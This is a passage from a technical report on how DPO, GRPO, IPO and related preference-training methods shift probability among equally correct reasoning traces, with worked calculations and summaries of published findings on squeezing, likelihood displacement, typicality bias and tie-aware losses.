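The right-hand side is zero when γ = κ/(κ + ε). With no entropy bonus (ε = 0), γ is 1 and the flow restores the reference's ratio, so any evening out in this equation comes from the entropy bonus. When ε = κ, γ is 0.5, which is the exponent that Slocum and colleagues tried for story writing.

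### How strong the pull is

At the values of β that developers normally use, neither version of the force changes the ratios between correct traces much in a short run. When β = 0.1, $g$ is almost a straight line with a slope of −0.025, so under the constant version γ falls by about 2.5% per unit of time, while the log-ratio between a correct trace and a wrong one grows by about 1.1 per unit. By the time training has doubled a correct trace's probability and cut a wrong one's to a hundredth, γ has fallen only to about 0.89, and 6:3:1 has become roughly 4.9:2.7:1.

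The corrected version is just as slow to restore a ratio. Assume that every correct trace meets wrong traces equally often, that the correct trace always wins, and that the wrong traces share one implicit reward. Let $w$ be the weight on a typical pair and $G$ the gap in implicit reward between right and wrong traces. The gap grows at a rate of $2\beta w$, since training raises the winner and lowers the loser. A small difference in implicit reward between two correct traces shrinks at a rate of $\beta w(1-w)$ times its size. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating from $G = 0$ gives the fraction of the difference that remains:

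$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+e^{G}}}$$

In the example with β = 0.1, $G$ is 0.53, so 86% of the difference remains. If training continues until the policy implies that correct traces beat incorrect ones 99% of the time, 14% of the difference remains. When correct traces always win, no comparison pushes B down, but A still catches up with B because its lower implicit reward gives it more weight.

A short DPO run with a small β is therefore a poor way to tell the two answers apart. If the run starts from the reference model, the corrected version predicts a slope of exactly 1 in the test described earlier, and the constant version predicts about 0.89. Training noise or a mix of trace lengths could easily hide this difference. A longer run from the displaced start suggested earlier would be a clearer test.

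### Does GRPO leave the ratio alone?

The theory's claim about GRPO also depends on how a trace's score changes its probability. In the replicator equation, two traces with equal scores have their log-probabilities raised by equal amounts, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Sinha and colleagues analyse gradient ascent on separate logits, under which a common correct trace becomes more likely relative to a rare one.

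The second version of GRPO in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's simulation updates logits in this way. Its average effect on the log-ratio of A to B is proportional to the difference in their probabilities and to the share of wrong answers. It therefore raises A relative to B at first, but has no average effect once the wrong traces are gone. Their second version of STaR has the same average effect, but stronger when correct answers are rare. The sharp contrast between the two methods, with one trace taking all the probability under one method and the frequencies only drifting under the other, is therefore partly due to the choice of equation.

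Experiments from 2026 give more reason to doubt that GRPO is neutral between methods. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) drop the assumption that each trace's probability changes independently. All traces share the network's weights, so reinforcing one changes the probabilities of others. They measure this coupling between two traces as the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the weights. If it is positive, rewarding one trace also makes the other more likely.

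They collected correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote for the MATH-500 set of competition problems, and had another language model sort them by method. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. This gives common methods an advantage even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose A and B use the same method, C uses another, and rewarding A raises B as much as it raises A. A and B both benefit from the 45% of samples that use their method, while C benefits from only 5%.

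Huang and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and trace length, GRPO and two related methods are very likely to concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy. In their training runs on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. Distinct methods also became harder to elicit when they prompted the models for particular strategies. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO did not prevent the drop in accuracy. But a run whose accuracy has collapsed is not a clean test of how training divides probability among correct answers, because much else has gone wrong by then.

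Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, apply the label "winner-takes-all" to GRPO, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reserve it for STaR. They mean that sampled answers compete for individual credit, which leads a model to settle on a few patterns. Their alternative keeps the total reward for a group of answers fixed but gives a larger share to correct answers that differ from the rest. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 46.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, 8.0 points above DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The gain suggests that rewarding different solutions can improve accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show whether GRPO had changed the ratios among correct traces.

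The coupling that Huang and colleagues measured comes from the network's shared weights, not from GRPO's reward. DPO trains the same kind of network, so making one preferred trace more likely can also make others that use the same method more likely. Neither version of $g$ includes this effect.

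## Third answer: DPO favours correct traces that were already common

DPO could make a model's most common correct solutions still more common in four ways. Common solutions may be the preferred response in more of the training pairs. Raters may slightly prefer one correct style to another, or they may like familiar text for its own sake. And because all traces share network weights, reducing the probability of a wrong answer can raise that of a common correct solution. Labels from a checker that looks only at the final answer don't depend on style or familiarity, so with those labels only pair frequency and shared weights matter.

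### How often each trace wins

The previous section estimated how fast DPO restores a ratio by assuming that every correct trace is paired with wrong traces equally often. That assumption fails if the pairs come from the reference model's own samples, because A is then preferred in six times as many pairs as C. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that only keeps the policy near the reference. In the first part, the push on each answer is multiplied by the probability of sampling that answer.

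The calculation below follows this push to the end of training. It is worked out here and does not come from a paper. Suppose every trace has its own adjustable score, a trace's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, and every correct trace always beats every wrong one. Let $u(a)$ be the change in trace $a$'s score since the start, and $m(a)$ the share of pairs in which $a$ is the winner. Against a wrong trace $b$, the gap in implicit reward is $\beta(u(a)-u(b))$, and gradient descent raises $a$'s score at the rate

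$$\frac{du(a)}{dt} = \beta\, m(a) \left\langle \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(u(a)-u(b))}} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets are an average over the wrong traces that $a$ meets. Late in training the gaps are large, so the 1 in the denominator stops mattering. Multiplying both sides by $\beta e^{\beta u(a)}$ then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, e^{\beta u(a)} \approx \beta^2\, m(a) \left\langle e^{\beta u(b)} \right\rangle$$

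If all correct traces meet the same mix of wrong ones, the last factor is the same for each of them, so $e^{\beta u(a)}$ grows at a rate proportional to $m(a)$. A trace that never loses never stops rising, so the starting values eventually become irrelevant and the ratio of $e^{\beta u(A)}$ to $e^{\beta u(B)}$ tends to $m(A)/m(B)$. In terms of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} \;\to\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{m(A)}{m(B)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

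When the pairs come from the reference model, $m$ is proportional to the reference probability, and γ = 1 + 1/β.

| β | γ in the limit | A : B : C in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 : 9 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 216 : 27 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | about 363 million : 177,000 : 1 |

Real training runs stop long before this limit, but the tilt towards A begins with the first update and early on hardly depends on β. By the time A's score has risen by 1, B's has risen by about 0.5 and C's by less than 0.2. The policy then produces a correct trace about 70% of the time, and the ratio has gone from 6:3:1 to about 14:4:1. C's probability has dropped from 0.05 to about 0.037, even though every pair that includes C pushes it up. With β = 0.5, the ratio reaches about 116:15:1 when the policy's implied probability that A beats a wrong trace is 90%.

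The nearest published result is a theorem by Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*. They assume that chosen answers come from one distribution and rejected answers from another, and that both distributions cover every possible answer. Rearranging their condition for DPO to reach a target policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\text{frequency of } y \text{ among chosen answers}}{\text{frequency of } y \text{ among rejected answers}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

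The same exponent applies, but the rejected answers now affect it too. Won and colleagues tested their theorem on a synthetic problem with β = 1, drawing the chosen answers from the reference model. In one version, they drew the rejected answers from the reference distribution raised to the power 1.75, so common answers were rejected more often than they were chosen. The formula predicts γ = 0.25 for this version, and DPO converged to that target. In the running example, this would turn 6:3:1 into about 1.6:1.3:1. Sampling frequency can therefore raise or lower γ, depending on which answers are rejected.

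A perfect checker never rejects a correct trace, so the denominator in this formula is zero for A, B and C, and only the late-training calculation applies. If the checker mislabels 1% of pairs at random, A also loses six times as often as C, so the frequencies cancel and the optimum returns to γ = 1, as in the first answer. But the errors start to correct the tilt only when the policy implies win rates close to 99%. If training stops before then, the policy tilts towards A almost exactly as it would with perfect labels.

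The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales its updates so that weights with small gradients move nearly as fast as weights with large ones. With one score per trace and large batches, Adam would remove most of A's advantage. A dataset in which A, B and C each win equally often would also remove most of it.

The calculation is hard to apply to real models mainly because long solutions hardly ever repeat word for word. If every sampled trace appears exactly once, $m$ is the same for all of them and γ = 1 among the sampled traces. The frequency effect can then occur only through strategies that many traces share. In the case from the first section where A and B are two wordings of one method and C is a different method, the methods start at 9:1. If all traces of a method shared a single score, then at β = 0.5 the methods would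 end at 729:1, while A and B would stay at 2:1. Real networks are somewhere between separate and shared scores, since Huang and colleagues found strong coupling between solutions that use the same method. The slope test could therefore give γ = 1 among the wordings of each method even while one method was crowding out the others.

### Small preferences between correct answers

The labels might instead include some preference between correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues objected that the optimal policy turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, by a factor of exp(difference/β). This effect favours common traces only if raters like the style the model already writes in.

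For example, suppose A, B and C are 200, 250 and 300 tokens long, and raters slightly prefer shorter solutions. They pick the shorter one 52.5% of the time when the difference is 50 tokens and 55% of the time when it is 100, which correspond to reward differences of 0.1 and 0.2. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the ratio 6:3:1 becomes about 44:8:1, which is close to γ = 2. If raters instead prefer longer solutions by the same amount, the ratio becomes about 0.8:1.1:1, which is close to γ = 0 and so resembles the second answer.

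This can happen even if no label compares two correct traces. Suppose a language model acts as the judge and is slightly more accurate on familiar solutions than on unusual ones. It ranks A above a wrong trace 99% of the time, but C only 97% of the time. The difference in reward between A and C is log(0.99/0.01) − log(0.97/0.03), or about 1.12. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of A to C by about 72,000, even though most people would regard 97% and 99% as equally good labels.

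These figures are for the optimum, and a short run ends far from it. If A and C appear equally often, by the time training has doubled the probability of the correct traces, the judge's bias has raised the ratio of A to C by only a few per cent. Preferences of this size matter most in long runs or when developers apply DPO repeatedly.

A model may also develop a preference that its labels don't contain. Cho, in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, reports hearing from students that DPO often produces an unreasonable preference for long answers, even when the desirable and undesirable answers don't differ in length. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand remark in a blog post. If it is right, the preference probably disadvantages common traces, because long traces usually start out less likely than short ones.

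### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' tastes do line up with what models already write. They cite findings from psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call the resulting preference typicality bias, and model it by adding a term to the reward:

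$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. So among equally good answers, γ = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters are biased towards typical text.

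To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether the more typical response, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, also got the higher helpfulness rating. A base model is trained only to predict text, not on preferences. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being judged more helpful.

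They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more likely one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people rated the responses in one of the datasets.

The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the regression that gave α = 0.57 used the average log-probability per token. For a trace of 200 tokens, α must therefore be divided by 200. With β = 0.1, this makes γ about 1.03 and changes a ratio of 6:3:1 to about 6.3:3.1:1. Using α = 0.57 without this correction would give γ = 6.7 and a ratio of roughly 164,000:1,600:1, which is not valid for long traces.

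The bias can still matter with an exponent this close to 1, because the probabilities of real traces differ by enormous factors. A response that is one standard deviation more typical per token has 42% higher odds of winning, whatever its length. At β = 0.1, this raises its relative probability at the optimum by a factor of 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. The optimal policy would therefore write noticeably more conventional text, even though the slope test would show almost no change in γ.

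A solution can be typical per token without being common. A long solution made of routine algebra can have a high average probability per token but a much lower total probability than a short solution with one surprising step. Raters with this bias would favour the long one. The typicality measurements also used base models, whereas DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference. If SFT has changed which solutions are common, the bias will favour solutions typical of the base model over those typical of the reference.

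The HelpSteer responses are assistant answers that people rated as equally correct, not reasoning traces that a checker verified. With a checker, α is zero and γ returns to 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts typicality bias as a cause of lost variety and adds that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it. But collapse didn't always occur in its experiments. With some combinations of model and dataset, outputs were more varied than the target distribution.

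### Where the probability of a rejected answer goes

A language model scores each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to one. When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one token, that token's score falls and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

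If the running example is a single choice among 103 options, one step of size 1 against a single wrong trace raises A's score by 0.30, B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.05. After rescaling, A's probability goes from 0.300 to 0.358, B's from 0.150 to 0.154, and C's from 0.050 to 0.046. The ratio of A to B to C changes from 6:3:1 to about 7.7:3.3:1, although the step targeted only a wrong trace.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that training against one option lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining option. They add that the effect tends to be stronger when the model is already confident, and when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with. Rejected options are often unlikely in off-policy DPO, where the pairs come from people or a different model.

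DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If each trace has its own separate score, the upward and downward pushes cancel out for every other trace, so only the two scores in the pair change. This is why squeezing didn't appear in the frequency calculation. In a real model, the pushes no longer cancel once the two answers diverge, because their later tokens follow different text. From there, at each point along the rejected answer, the model moves probability towards the continuation that was already most likely. This makes a common correct method more common if the continuation is the start of one, but reduces accuracy if the continuation is a common mistake.

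Ren and Sutherland trained six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 preference pairs from one of two chat datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer, paraphrases of each, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. The exception was the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Earlier in the same experiments, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers only from −130 to −90.

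The model predicts each token in this sequence from the preferred answer's earlier tokens instead of its own, so it would not necessarily generate the sequence itself. The sequence's rise still shows that next-token predictions became much more concentrated. The paraphrases are more relevant to correct traces, since a paraphrase of a good answer is usually good too. Paraphrases of the preferred answer lost probability faster than the preferred answer did. DPO therefore shifted the proportions towards the preferred answer's wording, whether or not that wording had been more common.

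They also found a partial remedy, which was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that DPO wouldn't push down the probability of answers that were already unlikely. This weakened the squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

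The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between two answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. *Smaug* (2024) reports that this happens on common datasets, especially those where the two answers in a pair differ by only a few edits. A correct solution and a copy of it with one mistake would form such a pair. The paper proposes a modified loss, DPO-Positive, which avoids this problem and outperformed DPO even on datasets where the paired answers were very different.

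Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and showed it in a very simple case. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token answers. The probability of the preferred token still fell by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

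Their explanation is geometric. A token's score is the dot product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, what they share cancels out, and the difference may point towards a third token. In a made-up example, the preferred token "No" has the vector (−2, 1) and the rejected token "Never" has (−2, 0), so the difference is (0, 1). If "Yes" has the vector (2, 2), a step in that direction raises its score twice as much as that of "No".

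For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the model's internal vectors, summed over the whole answer. This measure identified the pairs that cause the most displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

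Displacement, which is often cited alongside squeezing, doesn't necessarily favour common answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lower-case "yes". These are all acceptable answers, so here DPO moved probability from the most common acceptable answer to rare ones, contrary to the third answer.

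These three studies from 2024 track the probability of preferred answers, mostly in chat data. None of them measures the proportions among several correct solutions to one problem, and those proportions can stay the same when a preferred answer loses probability.

### What later work changed

Papers from 2025 confirmed that preferred answers often lose probability but gave different explanations. Guo and colleagues blame the loss function more than softmax or the geometry of the vectors. The part of the loss function that holds the policy near the reference should cover every possible answer, but in practice it covers only the answers in the training pairs, so nothing stops both answers in a pair from losing probability together.

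They prove that if the full version of this part is restored and an optimum exists, every answer outside the pairs ends at the same multiple of its reference probability, while the winners in the pairs end above that multiple. Correct traces outside the pairs therefore keep the reference's proportions among themselves but become less common relative to the correct traces that appeared as winners. Since common traces are more likely to appear in a sample, they would keep some advantage even after this repair.

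Won and colleagues interpret displacement as a sign of smoothing. They take the ratio of the target policy's probability to the reference's for each answer and rescale the ratios to sum to one, which gives a distribution over all answers. They argue that training reinforces a few answers if this distribution is concentrated on them, but flattens the policy if it is spread over many, and that preferred answers lose probability as the policy flattens. In their experiments on instruction-following data, the distribution was typically spread out. This suggests that displacement could accompany a more even policy, whereas Ren and Sutherland's results associate it with a more concentrated one. Both could be right, because a policy can become sharper at its peak while the rest flattens.

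Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, come closest to testing correct traces. They sampled 500 responses to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, took the five most probable correct responses as winners and five incorrect ones as losers, and left the model's single most probable response out of the pairs. DPO raised the average log-probability of the correct responses and lowered that of the incorrect ones. It also raised the log-probability of the omitted response, as expected from squeezing.

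They present a theorem that probability lost by a preferred answer goes mainly to the model's most probable output. The theorem can't hold for every network, because whether the most probable output gains depends on how its gradient aligns with the gradients of the two answers in the pair. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, "Yes" was the most probable token, with probability 0.99, and it lost nearly all of that probability. The arithmetic test is sounder evidence, but it covers one question and one small model. It also gives only the average over the five correct responses, so it can't show whether the most common one gained at the expense of the other four.

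Jian and colleagues give a formula for when a preferred answer loses probability in a single step. This happens when the gradients of the two answers in a pair are so similar that their dot product exceeds the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient. Huang and colleagues later measured this similarity between the gradients of correct solutions. If it is also strong between correct and incorrect attempts at the same method, lowering the probability of a failed attempt will also lower the probability of successful ones. A method that the model rarely uses because it usually gets it wrong would then become less common, while a rare method that it nearly always gets right could become more common.

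## Which pairs are compared and how they are labelled

The first answer relies on wrong traces sometimes being preferred to correct ones. Correct traces are preferred in only 73.1% of comparisons in the running example, but in all of them when the dataset is built with a checker. A developer would have to deliberately mislabel more than a quarter of the pairs for DPO to have the same optimum as reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0.

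### When the correct trace always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the closer the labels come to certainty, the less β keeps the policy near the reference model. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model fits only when the difference in their rewards is infinite. The formula for π* then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

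Human raters can produce the same problem. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer one answer to another, but only three raters see the pair. There is a 51% chance that all three pick the more popular answer, and the data then look as if raters always prefer it. Any pair that appears only once in the data looks equally certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this explains why ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be more robust than DPO. RLHF first trains a separate reward model, whose rewards stay finite in practice, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model. Stopping training early helps, but the result then depends on when training stops.

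With such labels, the DPO loss has no minimum. It approaches zero as the total probability of the wrong traces does, for almost any split of the remaining probability among the correct ones. The table shows the loss for several policies in the running example, with β = 0.5 and each correct trace in the same number of pairs.

| A : B : C | Wrong traces' probability, relative to the reference | Loss |
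|---|---|---|
| 6 : 3 : 1 | one millionth | 0.00071 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | one millionth | 0.00067 |
| 98 : 1 : 1 | one millionth | 0.00222 |
| 98 : 1 : 1 | one ten-millionth | 0.00070 |

The policy in the last row assigns almost no probability to B and C, yet its loss is slightly lower than that of the policy that kept the reference's proportions. Its slightly lower probability for the wrong traces offsets the effect of the very uneven split among the correct traces.

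When the error rate is held fixed, the loss still depends slightly on the proportions of the correct traces. By this report's own calculation, the loss at any given small error rate is lowest when γ = β/(1 + β), which is one third when β = 0.5. Gradient descent doesn't move the proportions towards that minimum, so the result gives the second answer less support than it might seem to. If every trace has its own score and appears in equally many pairs, gradient descent raises A, B and C by the same factor and leaves them at 6:3:1. If common traces win more pairs, it shifts the proportions towards A, as the frequency calculation in the previous section found. The proportions therefore depend on the optimiser, the mix of pairs and the stopping point as well as the loss.

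A related gap, which Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination, allows the loss to fall while both traces in a pair lose probability. Their remedy, described earlier, has to cover every possible answer. Nobody can list them all, but they prove that treating the answers missing from the data as a single item, with one shared ratio to the reference, gives the same optimum.

### Labels with a finite target

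The simplest repair is label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a small probability $s$ of being wrong. For a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $d$, the loss becomes

$$-(1-s)\log\sigma(d) - s\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − s, or $d = \log((1-s)/s)$. Dividing by β gives the target for the difference in log(policy probability / reference probability). Every pair has the same target, so the implicit rewards of A, B and C must all exceed those of the wrong traces by the same amount. A, B and C then have equal implicit rewards, and their proportions are 6:3:1.

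Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead change the objective. In their general version, training maximises some function of the probability that an answer beats a random alternative, minus the usual penalty. DPO corresponds to the function log(q/(1 − q)), which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses q itself, which can't exceed 1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the resulting loss for a single pair as

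$$\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

IPO trains the model towards a gap of ½ in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the IPO loss has exactly one minimum if the pairs cover every answer the reference model can produce.

When a checker labels the pairs, the ½ is the difference between a correct trace's probability of beating a random alternative and a wrong trace's. Let $q$ be the share of correct answers among the alternatives, and suppose a coin toss settles any comparison between two correct traces or two wrong ones. A correct trace then wins with probability 1 − q/2 and a wrong trace with probability (1 − q)/2, so the difference is ½ for any $q$. IPO on checker labels therefore has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward of ½ for each correct answer, and γ = 1 in both cases.

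Here are the endpoints for the running example:

| | β | Gap in implicit reward | All correct traces | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.296 | 0.099 |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.60 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.439 | 0.219 | 0.073 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.596 | 0.298 | 0.099 |

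Both methods also restore these proportions after a disturbance. Suppose noise moves the policy in the first row to 5:4:1 without changing its accuracy. The policy now implies that A beats a wrong trace 89.1% of the time and B 91.2%. The smoothed labels put both at 90%, so training raises A and lowers B. With unsmoothed labels, training would raise both, A slightly faster. IPO also raises A and lowers B, because A's gap has fallen to 0.41 and B's has grown to 0.64.

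The number of pairs that include A affects how fast the policy reaches the optimum, but not the optimum itself. Speed may still matter in practice, because near the optimum the restoring force from label smoothing is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the smoothing rate. The force at 1% smoothing is therefore only about a ninth of the force at 10%.

A finite target has a drawback, because it fixes how far a correct trace must improve on the reference, not how likely it must become. Suppose a correct trace starts at a probability of 0.001 and a common mistake at 0.2, so the mistake is 200 times as likely. IPO's loss on this pair reaches zero when the mistake is still 74 times as likely with β = 0.5, or 1.35 times as likely with β = 0.1.

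These results also assume that the loss uses the log-probability of the whole trace. If a developer divides that log-probability by the number of tokens, equal targets produce equal gains per token. A 400-token solution then gains about twice as much total log-probability as a 200-token one, so the proportions shift towards longer solutions.

### Scores instead of verdicts

A developer can also replace the checker's verdict with a graded score. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) have a language model score each solution from 0 to 1 on correctness, efficiency and coherence. They point out that right-or-wrong labels cannot rank two correct solutions. They treat a difference in scores as a difference in reward, and prove that the implicit rewards differ by the same amount at DPO's optimum.

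Correct traces then keep their relative frequencies under the reference model only if they score the same. Suppose correct trace A scores 0.7, correct trace B scores 0.9, and the reference model produces A twice as often as B. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of B to A by about 7.4, so it produces B about 3.7 times as often as A.

The proof assumes that the better solution wins with a probability that depends on the difference in scores. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this probability is never above 73%. In the training pairs, however, the higher-scoring solution always wins. If training treats those labels as certain, the optimal gap between the two solutions' implicit rewards is again infinite. Mohsin and colleagues find that the implicit rewards of their trained models rise roughly in line with the scores, but a run that stops early could produce that pattern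 without being near the optimum.

Their choice of pairs probably affects variety more than the scores do. For each of 450 mathematics problems, they prompt a model to use eight different strategies, then pair the best solution with each of the other seven. In this first stage of training, a correct solution that uses any other strategy can appear only as the rejected solution. They pair solutions this way because they want the model to choose the best strategy for each problem, and its accuracy at this rose from 35–46% to 68–78% across seven base models.

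### Pairs of two correct traces

So far, no pair in the running example compares A with B directly. Developers usually leave such pairs out. Chen, Yang and colleagues note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality, and that Qwen2's developers paired only the best and worst of several responses.

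A tie between two correct traces specifies how they compare with each other, which the other pairs do not. If each wins half the time, their ratio at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. A and B therefore stay at 2:1 even as other pairs push the probabilities of wrong traces towards zero.

The standard DPO loss has no label for a tie, so Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that do. One comes from Rao and Kupper (1967). With the setting that Chen and colleagues use, it gives these probabilities for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $d$:

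$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \log 3), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 8\,\sigma(d - \log 3)\,\sigma(-d - \log 3)$$

Under the Rao–Kupper model, two evenly matched answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. A tie is most likely at $d = 0$, so training on a tied pair pulls the two implicit rewards together. Davidson's (1970) model also gives evenly matched answers a 50% chance of a tie, but it pulls the rewards together less strongly. If noise has moved A and B to a ratio of 5:4, with β = 0.5, the Rao–Kupper loss pushes them back with a weight of 0.088 and the Davidson loss with a weight of 0.029. Plain DPO with the winner chosen by coin toss pushes them back with an average weight of 0.058.

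Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, kept the policy closer to the reference model but made its translations worse. Either tie-aware loss kept the policy closer to the reference than plain DPO on clear pairs alone did, with about the same performance.

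Their measurements on held-out tied pairs show how training changed the proportions among good answers. For two equally good translations, the difference in implicit reward, divided by β, is how far training has moved the log of their probability ratio from the reference model's. The average difference was close to zero for every method, but its standard deviation was not. The last two columns give the factor by which the ratio changed when the difference was one standard deviation.

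| Training on Chinese–English translation | Standard deviation, β = 0.1 | Standard deviation, β = 1 | Factor, β = 0.1 | Factor, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 13.2 | 7.9 | about 10⁵⁷ | 2,700 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 4.8 | 2.7 | about 10²¹ | 15 |
| Rao–Kupper loss | 1.3 | 1.7 | 440,000 | 5.5 |
| Davidson loss | 2.0 | 2.4 | 490 million | 11 |

Plain DPO without ties changed the reference model's probability ratio between equally good translations by very large factors, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other. The tie-aware losses reduced these changes a great deal, but at β = 0.1 even the Rao–Kupper loss typically changed the ratio by a factor of several hundred thousand. The log of that factor is the difference in implicit reward divided by β, so a difference of 1.3 gives e^13, or about 440,000.

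These figures measure scatter and can't be used to estimate γ, because the sign of each difference depends on which translation had the higher BLEURT score, not on which was more common under the reference model. The shifts could therefore favour common translations, rare ones or neither. Translations with similar BLEURT scores are also only a rough stand-in for two correct proofs.

### Choosing rare winners

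A developer who wants more variety than the reference model has can choose pairs that encourage it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which sampled responses are paired. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses, scores them and sets thresholds for good and bad. The winner is the most unusual good response and the loser is the most ordinary bad one. Depending on the experiment, a response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses rare words, or if another language model judges it so. The paper's stated aim is to make responses with equal rewards equally likely.

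In the running example, with 16 samples from the reference model, the rarest correct trace in the pool is C 56% of the time, B 41% and A 3%. If the developer picked a correct sample at random, it would be C 10% of the time, B 30% and A 60%. The push on a trace depends on how often it is the preferred one in a pair, so DivPO raises C most.

Whether the traces end up equally frequent depends on when the developer samples them. If the pairs come from the original model and stay fixed, C remains the preferred trace even after it becomes the most common, so training for long enough can push C past equal frequency. If the developer draws new samples as the policy changes, C stops being preferred once it becomes common, and whichever trace is now rarest is preferred instead. Lanchantin and colleagues tried both versions, which they call offline and online.

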